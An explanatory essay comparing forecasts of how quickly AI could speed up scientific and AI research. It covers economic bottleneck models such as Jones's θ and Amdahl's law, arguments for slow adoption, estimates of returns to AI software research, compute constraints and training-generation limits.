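In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AIs and robots could keep expanding even if every human died. Cotra thinks they will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives less than a 10% chance that they will reach it within 20. He has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread much more slowly than their early performance suggested, and he doubts that textbooks contain everything a chip factory's workers know. Cotra replies that a capable AI could learn such skills through training and trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligence might not need hundreds of millions of humanoid robots, because it could direct laboratory work and develop tiny machines that copy themselves.

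In a longer forecast, she told 80,000 Hours that there is a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers, which she described as 10,000 years of progress. Technology changed very slowly for most of those years, so the same amount of change would take far less time at the modern pace. Fitting it into the two decades after 2030 would therefore require a speed-up far smaller than the factor of 500 obtained by dividing 10,000 years by 20.

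### Why the estimates differ

| Forecast | When the clock starts | What arrives | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI does about as much research as people do | A century of progress across the economy | Under 10 years |
| Amodei | Millions of AIs are smarter than Nobel Prize winners | 50–100 years of biology and medicine | 5–10 years |
| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI | A vast population of AIs is superhuman | Molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft | 1–2 years |

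Part of the gap comes from different starting points. MacAskill and Moorhouse start counting when AI has only caught up with human researchers, so their decade includes the early years, when progress is still speeding up. In their model, a count that began in the fourth year would start at a factor of 20 or more. Cotra starts counting later, when AIs are already far better than people.

The estimates also cover different things. An average over the whole economy can rise quickly while some fields hardly move, but Amodei's figure covers a field in which every new drug has to be tested in patients. Cotra names single inventions, so her speed-up factor depends on how long people would have taken without AI. Developing molecular nanotechnology in two years is a speed-up of 50 times if people would have needed a century, and 250 times if they would have needed 500 years.

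The remaining disagreement is about delays. Amodei thinks some slow experiments are unavoidable, while Cotra expects AIs to acquire new physical tools quickly enough to avoid most of the waiting. A technology that needs five successive rounds of six-month experiments cannot arrive within two years, however clever the AI is, but it could easily arrive within ten.

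## The case for many years: the slowest research tasks set the pace

Many economists expect a much smaller speed-up than Amodei or Cotra does. Research consists of tasks that depend on one another, and the tasks that AI does not improve could hold back the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models this effect and calculates that if machines became infinitely good at the research tasks they already do, and people still did the others, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. A decade of progress would then take almost four and a half years.

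### Tasks, productivity and bottlenecks

Jones divides research into tasks such as choosing a question, growing cells, analysing data and checking the result. People can do all of them and machines can do some. His "machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The effect of AI on a field then depends on three quantities:

- γ (gamma), the share of tasks that machines do
- M, how productive the machines are, on average, at those tasks
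- θ (theta), how strongly the least productive tasks limit the whole

The pace of research is a kind of average of how much gets done at each task:

pace = constant × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output at a single task, and θ determines which kind of average it is. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and a machine makes one of them far more productive while the other stays the same:

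| θ | Kind of average | Pace if one task is 100 times as productive | Pace if one task is infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 times | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 times | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| −∞ | The minimum | No change | No change |

At θ = 1, plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another, as when two people pool their incomes. A rocket is closer to the bottom of the table, since it can't fly without an engine, however good its other parts are. Jones assumes that θ is below zero for research tasks, so the slowest ones always limit how fast research can go. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he summarized this as "bottlenecks kill infinities".

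### Amdahl's law

When θ is −1, the model follows Amdahl's law, a rule that computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole system. The law rests on the fact that times add up. If a program spends 50 minutes on one part and 50 minutes on another, and a new chip makes the first part instant, the program still takes 50 minutes. It is twice as fast, however good the chip is. In general:

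speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Adding up times and then converting the total back into a speed is the same as taking a harmonic average, which is why θ = −1 gives this result.

The same law applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip, because no vehicle can shorten the hour spent picking out items. They expect an AI to find other ways to shorten that hour, whereas Jones asks how much of it would remain.

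### Evidence that θ is near −1

Jones takes his value of θ mainly from his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They measured impact by citations and tracked scientists and inventors who had worked alone and in different teams. They gave each person a score, then found which average of the members' scores best predicted how often others would cite a team's paper or patent. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields, and it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. At −1, the weaker member's score counts for more, so joint work by two coauthors with scores of 1 and 9 would typically score about 1.8, rather than the simple average of 5.

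Jones also argues from history. Inverting the matrix for a large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced thousands of times faster. Telescopes and microscopes show far more than the human eye can see, but astronomers still don't know what dark matter is, and many diseases still have no cure. He expects AlphaFold to help drug developers but not to make drug discovery 10 times as fast, because so many experimental steps come after learning a protein's shape. Over the past 50 years, computers have become billions of times more productive, while average productivity across the economy has, by Jones's figure, only tripled.

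These examples make it hard to believe that a huge improvement in one task produces a huge improvement overall. They are less useful for choosing between θ = −1 and, say, θ = −0.5. As Jones said at the San Francisco Fed, progress in economics is hard to measure. Nobody knows how fast these fields would have moved without the new tools, either. If ideas were getting harder to find all along, as Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest, computers could have contributed a lot even though the pace of progress stayed steady.

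### Infinitely good machines

In his main examples, Jones assumes that θ is −1 and that a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people, roughly the split in the United States and other rich countries. If the machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks, research becomes 2.25 times as fast (1 ÷ (2/3)²).

The 1.5 is squared because the laboratory saves both time and money. Under these assumptions, machine tasks that take a third of the spending also take a third of the time. Removing that time makes the work 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory also no longer needs to spend much on machine tasks, so it can put its whole budget into people and get 1.5 times as much work from them. Multiplying the two gains gives 2.25.

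But much of a laboratory's non-staff spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, even infinitely good AI would make research only 1 ÷ (5/6)², or 1.44, times as fast, so a decade of progress would take nearly seven years.

That would still matter a great deal in the long run. Jones compares growth of 1.8% a year with growth of 2.6%, which is 1.44 times as fast. After 150 years, people would be about 15 times as rich as today at the lower rate and nearly 50 times at the higher.

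### Taking over the human tasks

The ceiling rises quickly once AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If people keep only a share ρ (rho) of their present tasks, and machines are infinitely productive at everything else, the formula becomes:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (ρ × 2/3)²

The maximum speedup is 4 times if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times if it takes over 90%. At 225 times, a decade of progress would fit into a little over two weeks. Jones's model therefore allows for very fast progress if AI takes over enough of the human tasks.

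We can also run the formula backwards to find how much automation each speed would require. The result depends on what money can do for the tasks that people keep. Jones measures progress per dollar, and his model contains no waiting time. Twice as much spending on a task always gets twice as much of it done. This is reasonable for examining tissue samples, since a laboratory can hire a second person with a second microscope. It doesn't work for a two-year animal study, which takes two years on any budget. If extra money cannot speed up the remaining tasks at all, only Amdahl's law is left, and the requirement is much stricter:

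| Speed-up | Time for a decade of progress | Human tasks AI must take over, if money can speed up the rest | Human tasks AI must take over, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 53% | 85% |
| 40 | 3 months | 76% | 96% |
| 120 | 1 month | 86% | 98.8% |
| 3,650 | 1 day | 97.5% | 99.96% |

So making a decade of progress in a year would require AI to take over between half and most of what researchers do, and making it in a day would leave people with at most one task in forty.

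All of this also assumes infinitely productive machines. With finite ones, Jones finds that a 10-fold pace requires machines to become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%. Automating tasks without improving the machines achieves little. In an example where machines start with half of all tasks, having them do every task at their present productivity makes research only 2.25 times as fast. But Jones considers the range of tasks AI can do more important than exceptional performance on a few. He concludes that if θ is −1, Amodei's country of geniuses will not make progress 10 times as fast, however many geniuses it has, unless they can do at least about half of the tasks that people do now.

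Telescopes, particle accelerators and nuclear reactors will not become infinitely productive either. AI can choose better targets for a telescope and extract more from the images, but the mirror still collects the same amount of light each night. Suppose that half of the machine budget, or a sixth of all spending, goes on equipment that AI does not improve. By Jones's formula, adjusted for this, AI would have to take over about 78% of human tasks to make research 10 times as fast, instead of 53%. Even if AI did every human task instantly, research would be at most 36 times as fast. On these assumptions, a decade of progress would still take more than three months without better or more plentiful equipment.

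Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that fully automated research would still be limited by how many researchers can usefully work at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technology explosion, since better tools can raise this limit. But he argues that economists have hardly studied how fast it can rise, so forecasts of the timing are incomplete.

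### Bottlenecks between fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast fields could make up for slow ones. Jones doubts this because he thinks bottlenecks arise both among the tasks within a field and when the economy combines the results of different fields.

Suppose half of all fields advance 225 times as fast and the other half 2.25 times as fast. The ordinary average speedup is about 114, but the harmonic average is only about 4.5. Health shows why the lower figure might be more realistic. A person needs a working heart, brain, liver and lungs, so curing every heart disease would add fewer years of life than one might hope if cancer and dementia remained.

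Other economists have built similar assumptions into models of the whole economy. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes one by Chad Jones (not Benjamin Jones) and Tonetti. Growth eventually accelerates in that model, but output is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Chad Jones has also calculated that infinite automation of all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of the economy, would raise output by just 50%. This figure follows from Amdahl's law, since 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

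Both results are about economic output, which can lag far behind invention. The slow path also depends on people continuing to do some of the essential tasks for decades, which Cotra and others dispute. A better-known forecast, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is even weaker evidence about the pace of technology. He estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years, but he left out any revolution in the process of science because he thought one unlikely within that time.

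### AI as normal technology

Progress may also be slow because people and organisations take a long time to make use of new abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. According to the British magazine Prospect, they expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields.

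Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a new ability, companies build products from it, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the early stages with language models, then code editors that use them, then individuals who make simple apps with those editors. Each stage has its own speed limit. People may not use a new ability much even when they have access to it. In September 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Organisations can also be slow to adapt. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

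Most of these delays come after an invention, so they affect when people will benefit from a drug or a machine more than when researchers will have a working version. But some would slow research itself. An AI system may have to fail in the real world before it can learn to do a job reliably. Self-driving cars took much longer than their developers expected because so many unusual situations arise on roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers have to wait for such failures to happen, and how people may not want to be the test subjects. If the same is true of laboratory work, AI could take over the first half of researchers' tasks quickly and need many years for the rest.

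Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient. The bottlenecks often involve regulation or other outside constraints. They don't expect self-improving AI to make much difference, because a better design does not remove a constraint outside the system. They acknowledge, though, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

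That concession matters to anyone using their argument to predict the pace of research. Hospitals and airlines adopt technology slowly because they have existing staff, customers and procedures. A company that builds a new laboratory around AI would have fewer of these obstacles, and competitors would have a reason to copy it if it worked. The argument is strongest where a new technology needs permission or where mistakes could kill people.

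### Automating the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have a different objection to the idea that AI researchers will advance much faster than everyone else. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary work.

They first argue that little of past growth can be traced to research and development (R&D). Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly a fifth, to public and private R&D. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Since employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, automating labour in general should be worth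 far more than automating research alone.

This estimate probably understates the role of new technology. Much of the equipment that businesses bought after 1988 did not exist before then, and buying more of the 1988 models would have brought smaller and smaller gains. The figures also describe the value of research at its past scale, not what would happen if research effort grew a thousandfold.

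Erdil and Barnett's other argument is about the order in which jobs will be automated, and it bears more directly on Jones's task share. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do, taken from a US government survey of occupations, and judged that only 6 required abstract reasoning alone. Those 6 included just one of the five most important tasks. The other 8 included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. If AI took over only the 6 reasoning tasks and all 14 mattered equally, the ceiling under Jones's formula would be about 7 times the present pace, or about 3 times if half of the laboratory's machine spending went on equipment that AI could not improve.

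The count is rough, because the 6 tasks include teaching and applying for grants, which are not steps in an experiment, and some of the other 8, such as planning studies, don't require manual work. An AI that can manage long projects could do those too. But a system that could do all 14 would need to see, move, coordinate with people and carry out long plans, and could also do most other jobs. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect several waves of automation across the economy before any dramatic acceleration in science.

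Epoch AI's article argues that broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does now. Even then, it predicts that AI would speed up science mainly through work outside research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. Relying on that work would delay the acceleration but ease the bottlenecks once it began.

### Is θ really −1?

Jones's ceilings are very sensitive to θ. If AI takes over 90% of human tasks and machines become infinitely productive, the maximum speed-up is about 3,400 times when θ is −0.5, enough for a decade of progress in about a day. The maximum falls to 225 times when θ is −1, so a decade of progress would take about 16 days, and to 58 times when θ is −2, so it would take about two months.

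The 2019 study cannot settle the matter, because it measured how coauthors with different citation records combine. Jones notes in a footnote that it varied people, not machines, although he thinks the same principles apply. The differences between coauthors are also small compared with those that AI might create. One scientist may have ten times the impact of another, but no laboratory has ever had a million times as much thinking for each experiment. We can only guess whether θ stays the same over that range. Laboratories might be able to reorganise more than the study suggests, for example by replacing an experiment with a simulation, or they might run out of useful things to think about much sooner.

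Not all economists who stress bottlenecks use Jones's kind of average. Agrawal and colleagues write that slow experiments and clinical trials could hold back science for a long time, but their model multiplies together productivity at four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. In this model, improving one stage can raise overall productivity without limit. If AI made the generation of ideas 100 times as productive, science would become 100 times as productive, even if testing did not improve at all.

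The choice of average also explains much of the gap between Jones and Forethought. When MacAskill and Moorhouse added laboratories to their model, with thinking as 70% of research effort, they in effect set θ at 0, which puts no ceiling on progress. With the same split and θ at −1, unlimited thinking would make research about 11 times as fast if all the money once spent on thinking went to laboratories. If that money could not speed up the physical work, the limit would be 3.3 times. On Jones's assumptions, a century of progress in a decade is just about possible, but a decade of progress in a month is not, unless AI also improves the physical part of research.

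### Can AI take over the bottlenecks?

People who expect faster progress are thinking of improvements to the physical part. Each of Jones's historical examples is a machine that does one kind of work. A telescope cannot produce a theory of dark matter, and a statistics program cannot collect better data. When such a tool removes one bottleneck, people have to deal with the next. AGI, by definition, could move on to the next bottleneck itself, at least where the work is cognitive. The history of research tools may therefore be a good guide to θ but a poor guide to how much human work will remain.

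Jones largely accepts this for pure mathematics and software design, where he writes that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. He is much less optimistic about experimental fields such as drug development and particle physics. The same equations apply to AI research if computing power is a bottleneck there.

New tools can also create new work for people. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall looked at particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but physicists still do a large share of the important ones. Unreliability could also slow the handover. A system with a 98% chance of getting each step right will complete a 50-step project without an error only about 36% of the time, so people will have to check its work until AI can do that too.

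Finally, Jones's multiples are for a fixed research budget. In his model, doubling the budget doubles the initial pace, so an economy that could build laboratories ten times as cheaply, or had ten times as much to spend on them, could far exceed his ceilings. Robots that build and operate laboratories would make this possible, and Cotra expects AIs to acquire such robots within a year or two. But extra laboratories would not shorten a series of experiments that must be done one after another.

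## How quickly the AI researchers themselves could improve

AI research is the first step in these forecasts, and it should suffer less than most fields from the bottlenecks Jones describes, because its experiments run on computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative projection is that research effort rises fivefold each year, without any feedback loop from AI improving itself. With such a loop, the same growth might take only months.

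AI could improve itself through better chips or better software. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more or faster chips, including algorithms, training data and training methods. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use better software almost immediately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for a sharp acceleration in AI progress on a fixed stock of chips, and most of the debate is about whether one could happen.

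### How much AI research AI does now

In August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work largely by itself, up from 1% in March, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the working time of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Until June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. OpenAI also reports that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

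These hours overstate how much the agents contribute. A person had to step in at least once on over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

Agents can handle longer tasks than before, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model could work for at least 16 hours in METR's tests, close to the longest METR can measure. The length of task AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that if this continued, AI could do research projects of several months by mid-2028.

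It is much harder to tell how much all this has sped up AI progress. Anthropic asked its staff, but METR (2026), reviewing the company's February 2026 risk report, considered the survey weak evidence. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

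Even an accurate measure of staff productivity would not show the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts that requirement at about 40-fold, describes this as far too high, and offers a guess that researchers working about 5 times as fast would be enough. The two figures reflect different assumptions about how much factors other than researchers' time, especially computing power, limit progress.

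AI progress has sped up, but probably for reasons other than AI automating the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, when AI was doing little AI research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automating AI research are still too small to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

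### Returns to research effort

Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays the same. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next improvement is also harder to find. The returns to research effort, written r, measure which effect is stronger. If the total research effort put into software so far doubles, r is the number of times the software itself doubles. (Jones used the same letter for something else.)

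In terms of the idea production function that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, r = λ ÷ β. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so the feedback loop fades. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took 4.5 months and λ were 0.75, MacAskill and Moorhouse's value:

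| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.6 months | 11 months | 33 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.4 | 3.9 months | 2.5 months | 1.2 months |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for the whole economy imply that r is only about 0.3. An intelligence explosion therefore requires AI software to be much easier to keep improving than technology in general.

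There is some evidence that it is. Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which gives central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The averages across the three are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Recent software improvements have doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. From that starting rate, progress would become ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, which would take about 17 months in total. A year of AI progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

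This calculation rests on very little data. The 90% intervals for r are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields r could well be below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses useful work in neighbouring ones. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, and some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from that growth. On the other hand, most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

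The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because duplicated work should keep λ below 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 0.75 and r stayed the same, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 30 months instead of 17.

Most importantly, Chan and colleagues did not account for a shortage of computing power. When Ho and Whitfill did, r fell below 1, to about a third of its previous value. The same research can therefore support a forecast of either accelerating or slowing progress, depending on how much AI research relies on computing power.

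### Three years of AI progress in four months

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned these uncertainties into probabilities. They imagine an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies its research labour by 900. The company gets no more chips and never pauses to check that the new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden then ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities:

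| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

It took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to ChatGPT. Making that much progress in four months would be a 9-fold speed-up, and making ten years of progress in four months would be a 30-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden do not expect a 30-fold speed-up to last a whole year unless someone finds a fundamentally different way to build AI.

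Most of the speed in a typical simulation comes from the initial jump in labour rather than the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software progress immediately becomes 8 times as fast. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so overall progress becomes 4 times as fast. Their median r is 1.2, and with their other median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The results for four months depend heavily on simulations with a bigger jump or a higher r.

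The r of 1.2 is largely a matter of judgement. Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of 1.4 from research on computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then reduced it to 3 because computing power would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer try ideas on ever larger computers, and to 1.2 because many of the easy improvements will be gone by 2030. If they had cut r by two thirds for fixed computing power, as Ho and Whitfill did, instead of by a quarter, the median would be about 0.5. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

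If the optimistic values are right, though, research capacity would grow enormously. Davidson and Houlden suggest that six years of AI progress might turn 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. That is 4,000 times as much thinking, before counting the improvement in its quality. The starting number of 30,000 may be too low, since Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AIs needed no more computing power than today's models.

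These would be years of AI progress, and biology and engineering might not advance as far. AI can practise mathematics and programming by making many attempts and checking the results automatically. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in a field like biology might depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. An AI could become superhuman at designing AI while still lacking the experience to run a good chemistry laboratory.

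### The computing-power objection

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. If a company suddenly had a million more researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting for computer time. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson sets out this objection with the same kind of average that Jones uses:

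pace = (½ × C^θ + ½ × L^θ)^(1/θ)

C is computing power and L is research labour, both set at 1 to begin with. When θ is below zero and C stays at 1, the pace of software progress can never exceed 2^(−1/θ), however large L becomes:

| θ | Fastest possible software progress |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | about 100 times |
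| 0 | No limit |

Epoch AI has used −0.4, a figure based on labour and equipment in American manufacturing. Published estimates for various parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit anywhere from about 2 to 100 times today's pace. At −0.4, software progress on a fixed stock of chips could be at most about 6 times as fast, which by Davidson and Houlden's accounting is only 3 times the recent overall pace of AI progress. Three years of AI progress in four months would require 9 times that pace, so it would be impossible without more chips.

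Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. The studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it a millionfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers were asked how fast progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Their median guess was 6 times as fast.

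Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. One explanation, from Chad Jones, is that firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever they have most of. Reorganising a factory can take years, but Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise their own research in days or weeks.

Davidson's most persuasive reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that these grow along with the models. Davidson responds that researchers have been able to run fewer such experiments over the past ten years, yet progress has not slowed. Researchers may also learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones,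 and AI can help choose which experiments to run. Chan and colleagues note that in some settings AI already predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work.

Davidson adds that researchers need only one route to better AI that avoids the bottleneck. If large experiments are too expensive, they could concentrate on better training data or on the software that lets a model use tools. He also finds it implausible that the limit is below 10 times today's pace, because he can think of many ways to use extra labour. This second argument is weaker, since people who believe in the bottleneck doubt that those ideas would add up to a tenfold speed-up.

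He concludes that θ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that computing power would not matter much until late in an intelligence explosion. In his formula, however, a thousandfold rise in labour makes progress 32 times as fast if θ is 0, but only about 10 times as fast if θ is −0.2. Forethought gives his tentative estimate of a 10 to 40% chance that, within a year and without more hardware, AI training could improve as much as if it were 100,000 times larger.

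OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows that its researchers compete for chips. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, the computing power used for certain training experiments on them fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. This makes it unlikely that chips were idle for lack of ideas, but it does not show how much faster progress would be with more researchers.

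In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computing power. They collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If the two are easy to substitute, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per researcher.

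By that test they can, because Whitfill and Wu's estimate corresponds to a θ of about 0.6, which would put no limit on progress. But when they measured computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, research labour and experiments appeared to be almost perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve practically nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong.

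### Generation time

Even if computing power were no obstacle, Chan and colleagues' equation would eventually give impossible results. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months, and if the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many more would fit into the next two months. The important question is therefore when the equation would stop being accurate.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the answer depends on generation time, the time needed to go once round the feedback loop. He illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They themselves now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

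2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computers would be infinitely fast. The result depends entirely on the loop becoming shorter without limit. Now suppose that each round takes at least three months, about as long as many of the largest training runs take today:

| Doublings completed | Time taken with no minimum | Time taken with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
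| 5 | 3.88 years | 4 years |
| 6 | 3.94 years | 4.25 years |
| 9 | 3.99 years | 5 years |
| Infinitely many | 4 years | Never |

Growth is still extremely fast with the minimum. Speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold increase, and by the end of the fifth year computers are 512 times as fast as at the start. But at most one new generation can arrive each week, and while the next model is training, the old AI researchers are still the ones preparing its successor.

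The minimum time needed to produce a new generation of AI limits how often AI can improve, but not how much each generation improves. Effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Fitting ten years of AI progress into one year with four generations would require a roughly 300-fold gain from each. Fitting it into a week with a single generation would require a ten-billion-fold gain.

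Companies might be able to shorten the time between improved models. They can improve a model repeatedly after its main training, without starting again. They can also use more efficient software to train a model faster, but then less of the efficiency gain goes towards making it more capable. A tenfold improvement in efficiency, for example, could cut a three-month run to nine days, but the resulting model would be no better. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training runs become shorter as progress accelerates, and the probabilities hardly changed. However, that version sets no minimum length for a run, so it doesn't show what happens if training cannot get much shorter.

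Some loops already take seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions and tools. Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks progress might accelerate as AI takes over from people, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. If the shortest useful loop took two weeks instead of three months, there could be 26 generations a year, which would make it much easier to fit years of AI progress into a few months.

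### Could it take twenty years?

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forecast posted online in August 2026, describes a much slower path. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) The forecast argues that language models think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people but learn slowly. They acquire deep new skills only when someone trains the next model, which takes weeks to months and depends mainly on computing power. Automating the human part of training would therefore not speed it up much.

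According to the forecast, AI will be able to build its own successors by 2028–2032, just as growth in computing power slows, partly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. AI would then spend several years making robots useful, and industry would spend several more converting factories to produce them. Some time between 2044 and 2050, robots would have built enough factories to multiply the supply of computing power by 1,000. Training new models would not become dramatically faster until then.

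This is meant as an upper limit. In the discussion below the post, its author gives a 50% chance that takeoff will happen by 2032, because someone could at any time invent a better way for AI to learn. Other readers objected that chip manufacturers would respond to shortages and that investors would pay for robot factories well before robots became profitable. The physical side of the forecast may also be too optimistic, because a thousand times as many chips would not necessarily make a single training run a thousand times as fast. The chips have to keep exchanging results.

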